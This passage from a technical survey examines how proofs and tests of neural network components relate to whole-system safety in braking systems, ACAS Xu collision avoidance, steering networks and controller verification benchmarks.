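| 28 | 50 | No | 9.93 | No crash |
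| 24 | 35 | No | 7.40 | No crash |
| 25 | 45 | No | 7.67 | No crash |
| 27 | 45 | Yes | 9.09 | No crash |
| 31 | 56 | Yes | 12.41 | No crash |

The network makes the same mistake in each of the first six rows, but the car crashes in only three. The rows are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often a missed vehicle leads to a crash. No one could have guessed the outcome from the picture. At 25 miles per hour, missing a vehicle 45 metres away was harmless and missing one 40 metres away caused a crash, but at 24 miles per hour, missing one only 35 metres away was harmless.

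The last two rows show two of the crash scenarios repeated with the vehicle ahead moved sideways, to a position where AlexNet recognises it. Speed, distance and brightness are unchanged, but neither run ends in a crash, which is good evidence that the missed detections caused the original crashes.

Among many pictures that Inception-v3 classified correctly, the search found one isolated picture that it misclassified, with the vehicle 4.88 metres away. This error could not affect whether the car crashed, because the car relies on radar at that distance and ignores the classifier. It would still look alarming to someone testing the network alone, since the vehicle is so close. In the simulation, the car crashes from 4.88 metres at any starting speed between 4 and 40 miles per hour, even with a perfect classifier. Neither retraining the network to recognise this picture nor proving that it recognises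 every similar one would prevent any of those crashes.

More errors are harmless when other parts of the car can catch them. Dreossi and colleagues built a second simulation, in which a car brakes when a small network detects a cow on the road. The network was right on 95% of the images held back from training. The researchers varied the cow's position, its rotation and the redness of the picture, and replayed the pictures that the network got wrong. In most of these replays, the car hit the cow. Braking in that design depended on the network's detections, so a mistake was much less likely to be harmless.

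An assessor should know the method's limits before relying on such a map. Breach finds the region boundaries by sampling, so they are approximate. The researchers linked distances in the simulation to distances in the pictures by hand. In the first study, each replay also pairs the starting conditions with a single picture, but a real camera delivers a stream of pictures, and the network might recognise the vehicle a moment later.

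A perfect classifier and an always-wrong one may not be the best and worst cases. Some controllers could behave worse with a network that detects a vehicle, loses it and detects it again than with one that never detects it. This seems unlikely for a braking system approaching a stationary vehicle, but a developer would need to check it for a steering system. To show that the network's errors are harmless under some conditions, the developer would have to consider every possible sequence of outputs.

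Even an approximate map helps us judge a component proof. Suppose a car maker supplies proofs of local robustness around 1,000 photographs of vehicles, 800 of which show a vehicle less than 30 metres away. In a car built like the one in the first study, those 800 proofs are irrelevant to collisions. The other 200 might be relevant if the car could meet those vehicles at speeds inside the region of uncertainty.

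### Networks that do have a specification

The specification argument is about perception, and it is much weaker for networks with other jobs, such as those that receive physical quantities and choose an action. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a network that guides an autonomous machine and must avoid a certain action when an obstacle is near. This property is directly about collisions, and stating it doesn't require defining what an obstacle looks like.

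ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system in the study by Clavière and colleagues, comes even closer to having a complete specification. It tells a drone whether to carry on or to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. Its designers first stored the best advice in lookup tables, which took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 networks to approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Because the tables contain all the intended answers, a developer can compare each network with the table it replaces.

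Both examples still need a check that the proved property bears on a hazard. A network several hundred times smaller than its tables will disagree with them in places, but a disagreement matters only if it lets the aircraft come too close, which Clavière and colleagues define as within 500 feet. They have to model how both aircraft move to find out whether that happens. The tables might also contain bad advice, which a faithful network would reproduce. For the autonomous machine, Marzari and colleagues ask whether some forbidden actions are only marginally unsafe and perhaps acceptable. An ordinary yes-or-no proof doesn't distinguish these from more dangerous actions.

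Vision networks remain the hard case, and the system-level method doesn't fully solve it. Seshia and colleagues concede in their 2018 survey that the constraints derived from a system's requirement guide the search for counterexamples but do not specify the network. In the braking study, for example, the analysis can direct attention to vehicles 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 miles per hour, but the set of all real photographs that fit this description is as hard to define as before. The analysis also doesn't establish how many detections in a row the network may miss before a crash becomes unavoidable. Later researchers have tried to state such limits in contracts for perception.

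Without a statement of this kind, the search can find crashes but cannot prove that there are none. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that their framework could also produce proofs if someone proved the results for the two extreme classifiers and then systematically covered the whole region of uncertainty. For the second step, the system-level method would need a component proof about the network on exactly the inputs that matter.

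Proofs about errors that are harmless today are also worth keeping, because a change to the car's design can make those errors dangerous. If the maker fits a cheaper radar that reaches only 20 metres, the network's answers about vehicles 25 metres away begin to matter, and the developer has to map the region of uncertainty again. A robustness proof around a picture of such a vehicle still holds, because it never depended on the radar. If the developer updates the network instead, the old component proofs no longer apply, but Zheng and colleagues note that engineers may not have to verify the complete system again if they can show that the new network meets the same obligations towards the rest of the system as the old one did.

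## Checking whether component results predict system behaviour

An assessor with a correct proof of a relevant property would like to predict that if the network does well alone, the system around it should be safe. Researchers have tested this prediction. One team proved properties of a set of aircraft networks, and another later analysed the closed loop around the same networks. Other teams scored driving networks on stored images and then let them drive.

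### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

The aircraft networks are the 45 that replace the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, and tested it on ten properties of these 45 networks.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second), to the left or right.

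Here are five of the ten properties:

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder 1,500–1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching, both aircraft fast | Anything except "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder 250–400 feet away, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| Intruder very distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
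| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested |

The verifier proved six of the ten properties for every network tested. It proved a seventh for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The verifier used floating-point arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues cannot rule out false proofs caused by rounding.

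The property in the top row is nearly irrelevant to avoiding a collision, although it sounds like a safety requirement. It applies when the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so the gap closes by at least 1,940 feet every second. From 1,800 feet away, they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so if the two are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. In the second row, the aircraft are at the same altitude and already less than 500 feet apart, which closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu count as a collision.

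These properties are still reasonable checks that a network gives sensible advice, but they do not establish that a drone following the advice stays safe. Katz and colleagues knew this, and suggested combining their method with another one to check whether it does.

The counterexamples need as much interpretation as the proofs. When 35 networks violated the property about a distant, slow intruder, Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep favouring one when none is needed. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

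### Searching backwards from a collision

Five years later, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

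Their method first adds a step in front of the networks that rounds positions to the nearest cell of a 500-foot grid, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. Each network then has a limited number of possible inputs, and running it on each one gives its output. This doesn't require analysing the inside of the network, so the method works for networks of any size or type.

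The search then starts from the collisions and works backwards. Bak and Tran divide all the possible collision states into boxes, using 4 ranges for the drone's position, 11 for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the drone's heading, along with 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of encounter (the aircraft fly level throughout, or their altitudes converge):

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200.$$

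For each box, the program calculates every state from which a given turn would bring the aircraft into the box one second later. It runs the networks on those states and keeps only those where the networks would advise that turn. It then repeats this for the second before. If no states remain, no flight can end in that box. If the remaining states reach back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, a flight can begin normally and end in a collision.

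A collision found this way might result from the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed the flight on the original networks without rounding. Their program usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute.

### How the aircraft collided

In the most troubling case, an intruder approaches the drone from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 750 miles per hour), while the drone flies at 114 feet per second (about 78 miles per hour). The drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, and a calculation from the published starting positions shows that without any advice they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the network advises a weak right turn. It keeps the drone turning right for almost a minute, back into the intruder's path, until the two are 254 feet apart.

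None of the ten properties applies at any moment of this flight, so every network could satisfy all ten and the collision would still happen.

In another case, the intruder crosses from the left at 1,113 feet per second. The network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the drone collides with it 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent the collision by letting the drone turn earlier. But the drone may already have had enough time, because a rough calculation from the same flight suggests that a strong right turn held from the start would have kept it about 2,500 feet from the intruder's path.

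A third collision takes 159 seconds to develop, and Bak and Tran think the root cause is probably a jump in the angle that represents the direction to the intruder. This angle ranges from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps from one end of the range to the other when the intruder passes directly behind the drone, even though the actual direction has barely changed. At that moment, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. A local robustness proof would be unlikely to reveal this fault, because the network receives −180 and 180 as the two most distant values possible even though they describe the same direction.

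### Where the system is safe

The collisions often involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the drone's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, they proved that the system never allows a collision in this range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

This proof covers the whole system, but only with the rounding step in front of the networks. The original networks may behave differently between the rounded values, and Bak and Tran say explicitly that the proof does not show that these networks are safe. A manufacturer could install the rounding step in the aircraft so that the proof applies to the system in use. Bak and Tran expect this to make the controller slightly worse.

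The safe range does not extend much lower. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the search eventually found a collision in the original system with the drone flying at 964.1 feet per second. This barely counts as a collision, since the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same altitude.

Some slower encounters are safe too. Earlier researchers had proved a simpler relative of ACAS Xu safe with the drone at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, which took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe with the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two fixed speeds in about a minute. An assessor who saw only that result could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the whole system was safe.

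### What random simulation would have found

Could ordinary testing have caught these faults? Developers had previously evaluated the networks on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size, choosing the starting conditions at random from the whole operating range and keeping their own assumptions of perfect sensors and a straight-flying intruder. They ran 100 batches for each kind of encounter:

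| | Level flight | Altitudes converging |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Chance that a batch contains none | Practically zero | About 93% |
| Fastest drone in any random collision (feet per second) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest drone in a collision from the backward search (feet per second) | 882 | 964 |

With an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, the probability that a batch contains none is $e^{-0.07} \approx 0.93$ if collisions occur independently. A developer who ran one batch with converging altitudes would therefore most likely have reported 1.5 million encounters without a collision.

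In level flight, random testing easily showed that the system was unsafe, but it gave a misleading picture of when collisions happen. In the collisions it found, the drone averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. (One sentence in the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft, but the averages are clear.) Someone who saw only these runs might have concluded that a drone flying above 500 feet per second was safe. A search guided by a margin score might have done better.

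The earlier evaluation instead estimated the probability of a near collision. Its developers drew encounters from realistic flight patterns, included sensor errors, and arrived at about 1 in 10,000. Evaluators of such systems commonly compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as this one did when the intruder approached from behind.

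These results concern networks that compress an early prototype of the ACAS Xu tables. They do not show that the deployed tables are unsafe, or separate faults caused by the compression from faults already in the prototype. Some of the speeds are also extreme, since few drones flying at 78 miles per hour will meet an aircraft flying at 750. But both speeds are within the range for which the designers trained the networks, so a claim of safety over that range is false.

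The case also doesn't show that component properties are useless in general. Katz and colleagues chose properties that expressed sensible advice, and nobody had derived them from the requirement that the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran's proof also depends on facts about the networks, millions of them, each describing what the networks advise for particular inputs. These facts support a conclusion about collisions because the analysis also includes how the aircraft move.

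### Scoring driving networks before they drive

The ACAS Xu study covers one system. Research on driving networks gives some idea of how often component results mislead, although it uses tests instead of proofs. In *offline testing*, researchers give a network stored pictures and compare its answers with the right ones. In *online testing*, they let the network control a car, usually in simulation, and measure where the car goes. The comparison also matters for proofs, which can extend an offline result to every picture near the stored ones. If small errors on those pictures are weak evidence of how well the car will drive, proving that the errors are small will add little.

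In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car through a town. They varied the training data, network design and training method, and measured each network at up to 11 stages of training. The offline score was the network's average squared error in steering angle on pictures recorded while an expert program drove. The online score was the share of 25 trips the network completed in a town it had never seen.

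The correlation between the two was only 0.39, so steering error accounted for about 15% of the variation in driving success ($0.39^2 \approx 0.15$). This figure probably understates the relationship across all the networks, because Codevilla and colleagues first discarded the half with the worst offline scores, and narrowing the range usually weakens a correlation. But a developer normally chooses among networks that all score fairly well.

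Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of its trips. The network that always crashed tended to turn at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. One large mistake at a junction is enough to end a trip, but it hardly changes the average error over thousands of pictures.

Improving the offline tests made them predict driving much better. When Codevilla and colleagues added pictures from two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. These pictures resemble what the car sees when it has gone off course, so they test whether the network can recover. Changing the error measure also helped. In 12 comparisons, each between a few networks that differed in one respect, the network with the lowest squared error drove best 6 times. The network that least often made errors that were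 large relative to the correct steering angle drove best 10 times.

### Why the loop changes the test

The side cameras help because a network in a closed loop influences which pictures it will see. A common component-level measure leaves this out. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error as

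$$G = \sum_x \mathbf{1}\,[f(x) \ne f^*(x)]\; p(x),$$

where $f^*(x)$ is the right answer for input $x$, the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $p(x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes up in service. They note that $G$ matches a quantity that safety engineers already use, the probability that a system fails on a random demand.

The formula is straightforward if $p$ is fixed, but in a car $p$ depends on $f$. A network that steers slightly too far left brings the car closer to the kerb, where the camera records pictures it rarely records when the car is driven well. If the network handles those pictures poorly, the car drifts further. So an estimate of $G$ from an expert's driving uses the wrong $p$. The formula also counts every wrong answer equally and ignores the order of the mistakes.

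Like Seshia and colleagues, Bensalem and colleagues recommend starting with the whole system and then analysing its AI components in detail.

### A study and its replication

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) looked for runs in which offline and online tests gave different results. They took three publicly available steering networks and generated 90 driving scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees on pictures from a car that followed the road correctly. It passed the online test if the car it steered stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

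| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The tests disagreed in 45% to 63% of the scenarios, depending on the network, almost always because the offline results were too optimistic. The two exceptions were borderline cases in which Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car had stayed in its lane only because the road was short.

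Across the three networks, the car strayed in 74 of the 76 runs that failed offline, so a bad offline result was a reliable warning. But it also strayed in 150 of the 194 runs that passed offline, or 77%, compared with 83% of all runs, so passing offline was hardly any reassurance. The networks also drove poorly, at least in this simulator, and offline results and driving results would probably disagree less for networks that rarely leave the lane.

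Small errors can add up to large departures. The researchers based their limit of 2.5 degrees on a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, or 8.3 metres per second. If its direction is wrong by 2.5 degrees, it moves sideways by $8.3 \times \sin 2.5^\circ \approx 0.36$ metres each second and is a metre off course after 2.7 seconds. With an error of only 1 degree, it is a metre off course after about 7 seconds if the network doesn't correct it. In one scenario, the network's error was below 1 degree on every stored picture, yet the car it steered ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

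Ul Haq and colleagues also hoped to save money by identifying conditions, such as straight roads, in which they could trust the offline result. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting agreement was right 71% of the time.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, 2023) repeated an earlier version of this study and did not confirm its main result. They objected that the correct steering angles in the original study came from the simulator's autopilot, which stays in its lane and so sees different pictures from a network that is leaving the lane. They also objected that the study averaged the error over the whole run, so a long stretch of good driving could hide a few bad seconds at the end.

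They retrained two of the networks to drive a small radio-controlled car and a simulated copy of it around an 11-metre track. To make the car leave the road, they corrupted its camera pictures with effects such as fog and blur. They measured the steering error only during the three seconds before the car left the road, using the angle from the most similar picture in the training data as the correct one. Each network had 18 failed runs and 18 normal ones in each setting. In simulation, judging a run by the network's error matched the car's behaviour in 94% of runs for one network and 100% for the other. On the physical car, the figures were 83% and 86%. When they went back to averaging the error over the whole run, the offline test again missed many failures.

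Both results can be true, because the studies measured errors on different pictures. Ul Haq and colleagues used pictures from a car that stays on course, which are what a developer or assessor has when trying to predict failures before the network has driven anywhere. Stocco and colleagues used pictures from the last three seconds before a car failed, which exist only once it has failed. Their result is good evidence that the network is usually wrong just before the car leaves the road, which is unsurprising when the cause is a corrupted picture, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the failure from the network alone.

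Some network errors in the replication also did no harm, like some of the missed vehicles in the emergency-braking study. On the physical car, one network had a large steering error in four runs in which the car drove safely. In one of these runs, the human driver who supplied the correct angles had been going fast and had to straighten up after a bend, while the network drove straight. In another, the network began a left turn a few frames before the human did. Stocco and colleagues attribute these errors to a difference in driving style.

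### Testing a component on inputs from real runs

When offline tests use the wrong inputs, developers can instead record the inputs that a component receives in the full system. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for a driving system's planning module, which decides where the car should go. Their tool records the messages between the system's modules during full simulated drives and uses them to rebuild the planner's inputs. Tests of the planner alone then reproduced all 658 collision failures from the full simulations, and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by between 44% and 78%.

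Component tests can therefore be used to study a known collision or check whether a repair has worked without rerunning the whole system. The repair check is limited because a changed planner would steer the car differently, and from then on the recorded inputs would no longer match the ones it would receive. Someone also has to run the whole system first to find the collisions.

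## Deriving the network's property from the system's requirement

When a developer derives the network's property from the system's requirement, proving that property supplies the missing premise in a proof that the system meets its requirement. This approach works for small control systems, and it is the best case for verifying a network on its own. Nobody derived the ACAS Xu properties this way from the requirement that the aircraft stay apart.

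### Contracts and how they combine

A *contract* for one part of a system states what the part may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. Engineers combine contracts by checking that each part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumptions.

A car approaches a parked van at 18 metres per second and must stay more than 5 metres from it. The brakes guarantee a stop within 27 metres, assuming a dry road, and the controller guarantees to apply them within 0.2 seconds of a detection. The car travels 3.6 metres in that time, so the requirement on the car becomes a requirement on the network, which must detect the van while it is still more than 27 + 3.6 + 5 = 35.6 metres away. On a wet road the brakes' assumption fails, and the car may come within 5 metres of the van even if the network meets its requirement.

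This chain runs one way, from the picture to the brakes. In a closed loop the reasoning looks circular. The network's outputs are good only if its inputs stay inside the proved set, and its inputs stay there only if its earlier outputs were good. Induction over time removes the circle. The developer finds a set of states $I$, called an *invariant*, and proves four statements:

- The system starts in $I$.
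- Every state in $I$ is safe.
- Whenever the system is in $I$, the network's inputs satisfy the assumption in its contract.
- If the system is in $I$ and the network's output satisfies the guarantee, the next state is also in $I$.

If a verifier then proves that the network fulfils its contract, the system stays in $I$ forever. Proving the four statements doesn't require looking inside the network, so control engineers can use their usual methods. The network verifier needs no information about wind or brakes.

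### Keeping a car on the road in a crosswind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, work through a complete example, which they adapted from a 1990 exercise by Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide, so it must stay within 3 metres of the centre while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step:

- the wind $w$ changes by at most 1;
- the sideways position $p$ changes by the sideways velocity $v$ plus the new wind;
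- a sensor measures the new position with an error of at most 0.25, giving a reading $s$;
- a neural network $f$ receives the new and the previous reading, and the car adds the network's output to $v$.

The property to prove about the network is

$$|f(x,y) + 2x - y| < 1.25 \quad\text{whenever } |x| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |y| \le 3.25,$$

where $x$ is the new reading and $y$ the previous one. It looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning. If the car was at $y$, is now at $x$ and keeps moving in the same way, it will next be at $x + (x - y) = 2x - y$. An output of exactly $-(2x - y)$ would cancel this and bring the car back to the centre. The property lets the network miss that ideal output by up to 1.25. If the readings are 1 and then 2, for instance, the car is heading for 3, so the output must lie between −4.25 and −1.75.

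Daggitt and colleagues carried out the system proof in Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs, but it is short enough to do by hand. Number the time steps, and let $d$ be the change in the wind and $e$ the sensor error. The next position is

$$p_{n+1} = p_n + v_n + w_{n+1} = p_n + v_{n-1} + f(s_n, s_{n-1}) + w_n + d_{n+1}.$$

The previous step moved the car by $v_{n-1} + w_n$, which therefore equals $p_n - p_{n-1}$. Substituting this gives

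$$p_{n+1} = 2p_n - p_{n-1} + f(s_n, s_{n-1}) + d_{n+1}.$$

Each position is the reading minus its error, so

$$p_{n+1} = \bigl[f(s_n, s_{n-1}) + 2s_n - s_{n-1}\bigr] - 2e_n + e_{n-1} + d_{n+1}.$$

Now suppose the last two positions were within 3 metres of the centre. Both readings were then within 3.25, so the component proof applies and the bracket is smaller than 1.25. The sensor errors add at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. Hence

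$$|p_{n+1}| < 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3.$$

The new position is also within 3 metres, and the same argument applies to the next step. If the car starts at the centre with no sideways velocity and no wind, its first two positions are 0 and at most 1, so the induction can begin and the car never leaves the road.

Proving local robustness could not substitute for proving this property. A network that always outputs zero is perfectly robust, but if the wind changed once by 1, the car would drift another metre at every step and be 4 metres from the centre after four steps.

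### Changing the assumptions

If the wind can change by up to 1.5 at a time, the bound becomes 1.25 + 0.75 + 1.5 = 3.5, so a position may be as far as 3.5 from the centre and a reading as far as 3.75. The component proof covers readings only up to 3.25, so the induction fails. That proof is still valid, because it does not depend on the wind.

The car can really leave the road in this case. If it starts at the centre and the wind rises by 1.5, the car moves to 1.5. Suppose the sensor reads 1.25 and the network outputs −1.3. This output satisfies the property, because −1.3 + 2.5 − 0 = 1.2. If the wind then rises by another 1.5, to 3, the car's next position is 1.5 − 1.3 + 3 = 3.2.

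The derivation also gives the developer a way to repair the proof. If the wind changes by at most $d$ and the sensor errs by at most $e$, the tolerance left for the network is $3 - d - 3e$, and the component proof must cover readings up to $3 + e$:

| Largest wind change | Largest sensor error | Tolerance left for the network | Readings to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
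| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.45 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 3.1 |

If gusts are stronger, the developer can train a more accurate network and verify it to within 0.75. Or, as in the last row, the developer can buy a better sensor and keep the old network and its proof. Few robustness certificates allow this choice, because their $\varepsilon$ isn't connected to the width of a road in this way.

### Joining the two proofs by machine

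A hand derivation leaves room for a mistake at the join. The network in the example does not receive metres. The software first converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 into a number between 0 and 1, by adding 4 and dividing by 8. In those units the network property becomes

$$|f + 16x_0 - 8x_1 - 4| < 1.25, \qquad 0.09375 \le x_0, x_1 \le 0.90625,$$

which nobody could easily recognise as a statement about a road. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of linking the two versions the *embedding gap*. Developers usually write the property separately for the training software, the network verifier and the proof checker, and only an informal judgement connects the three versions.

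The Vehicle tool lets the developer write the property once, in metres. It translates the property into queries for the network verifier Marabou and into a statement that the proof assistant Agda can use. Networks often fail to learn such properties from data alone, so Vehicle can also turn the property into a training penalty. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy the property, so someone still has to run the verifier after training. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the verified network file, and if a developer retrains the network and forgets to verify it again, the Agda proof fails.

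However, Agda uses Marabou's result without checking it, and the proof assumes exact real-number arithmetic, so the doubts about verifiers and rounding that apply to any component proof apply here too. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario. A real steering network would also have to follow a route and avoid obstacles.

### Starting from a proved control rule

The crosswind model moves in discrete steps, whereas real vehicles move continuously. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) present a method for continuous motion, called VerSAILLE, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. It derives the network's property from a control rule already proved safe.

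The rule, called a *control envelope*, lists every acceptable action in each state without choosing among them. Engineers prove in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for machines that move continuously under software control, that any controller following the rule keeps the system safe. A tool called ModelPlex then turns the rule into a formula relating the state to the chosen action. The property to verify is that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state of the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that if the verifier establishes this property, the system stays safe indefinitely under the network's control.

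In their cruise-control example, a car closes in on another car that travels at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $B$ the strongest braking. Under full braking the gap shrinks by a further $c^2/(2B)$, so the invariant is

$$p > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p \ge \frac{c^2}{2B}.$$

The network chooses a new acceleration at least every $T$ seconds. If it chooses zero, the gap shrinks by $cT$ and the closing speed stays the same, so this choice is acceptable only if

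$$p - cT > \frac{c^2}{2B}.$$

Teuber and colleagues set $B = 100$ and $T = 0.1$. Suppose the gap is 5 and the closing speed is 25. Full braking needs a distance of $625/200 = 3.125$ to bring the closing speed to zero, so the car can still avoid a collision. Coasting for 0.1 seconds would cut the gap to 2.5, which is less than full braking needs. The network therefore has to brake, and by the general form of the rule, it needs at least 22% of full strength. One of Teuber and colleagues' trained networks made a wrong decision close to this state, and the simulated car crashed.

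The rule contains squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. (The crosswind property is linear, so Vehicle can handle it.) Teuber and colleagues built a tool called N³V that divides a nonlinear property into linear queries and checks each possible counterexample against the exact formula. For one of their aircraft networks, a straightforward expansion of the property could have produced 39 trillion cases, but N³V needed about 19,000 queries.

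### What the control rules revealed

The case studies produced both proofs and counterexamples:

| Network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 256 ReLUs | Unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs | 1.5–5 minutes |
| The same network after retraining | Proved safe except at gaps of 0.08 or less | 1–5 minutes |
| Aircraft, previous advisory "do not climb" or "do not descend" | Proved safe against an intruder in level flight | About 20 minutes each |
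| Aircraft, six other previous advisories | Unsafe | 3.7–5.5 hours each |
| Airship steering in wind | Potentially unsafe actions for large parts of the input space | 4.1 hours |

For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues started about 13% of the new training runs in the regions where the network had chosen unsafe actions. After two rounds of retraining, the network still chose unsafe actions only in a small region of tiny gaps and low speeds, which they suggest leaving to a conventional emergency brake. The resulting guarantee holds for a trip of any length.

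The aircraft networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The control rule came from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues on a related collision-avoidance system. In one counterexample, the network's advice changed from a climb to a strong descent, and six seconds later the two aircraft were within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The two positive results do not cover the "clear of conflict" advisory, and the researchers found counterexamples for those two networks as well when the intruder was climbing or descending.

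The network had flown the airship in simulation for 30,000 time steps without a crash. Its training and testing used random gusts, and the dangerous sequences of gusts were so unlikely that none occurred. The proof attempt covered every gust within the allowed strength.

A counterexample in these studies is a state in which the network breaks the control rule. It need not lead to an accident, because a rule can be stricter than safety requires. Teuber and colleagues traced some of the cruise-control and aircraft counterexamples to collisions or near collisions, which is much stronger evidence than the number of regions. For the airship, they describe the actions only as potentially unsafe.

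The largest network they verified had 270 ReLUs, far fewer than the image classifiers in VNN-COMP, but the proof covers the network's whole operating range instead of small boxes around test inputs. The method also needs a proved control rule, and the running times don't include the work of finding one.

### Calculating where the system can go

Without a control rule, a developer can calculate the system's *reachable set*, which is all the states it can get into from a given set of starting states. A reachability tool begins with the starting set and uses a network verifier, or something very like one, to calculate limits on every output the network could produce there. It combines these limits with the equations of motion to find all the states the system could occupy when the network next acts, then repeats both steps until the end of the chosen period. If none of the calculated sets contains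 an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

The weakness of this approach is that approximation errors feed back into the next step. Suppose the state is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, the network outputs $u = -0.5x$, and the next state is $x + u$. The state halves at every step. A tool that keeps only the ranges has $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $u$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so it calculates that the next state is in $[-1.5, 1.5]$. After ten steps, the system has settled to a true range of about ±0.001, but the calculated range has grown to about ±58.

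Keeping $x$ as a symbol or splitting the starting set helps here, as it does for a network alone. Neither remedy is complete, and splitting takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables.

The result also applies only up to the end of the chosen period. Teuber and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by using NNV, a reachability tool, to prove that their cruise-control system never leaves its invariant. NNV could not represent the curved edge of the invariant, so they had to leave out the states closest to it, where a network is most likely to make a fatal mistake. With one choice of settings, the tool then "verified" both the retrained network and the original, although the original was known to crash.

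### Results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuously moving systems, has a category for neural controllers. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools and 12 benchmarks. A year later Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four of those tools on the same 12. These are some of the 2026 results:

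| Benchmark | State variables | Time horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 second | Three tools proved it, one found a violation |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 seconds | All four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, one gave no answer |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 seconds | One tool proved a reduced version |
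| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 seconds | No tool proved the full version |

The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The longest any tool proved a full benchmark safe was 20 seconds, for a cart on a spring. The starting sets are often narrow too. In the cruise-control benchmark, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2.

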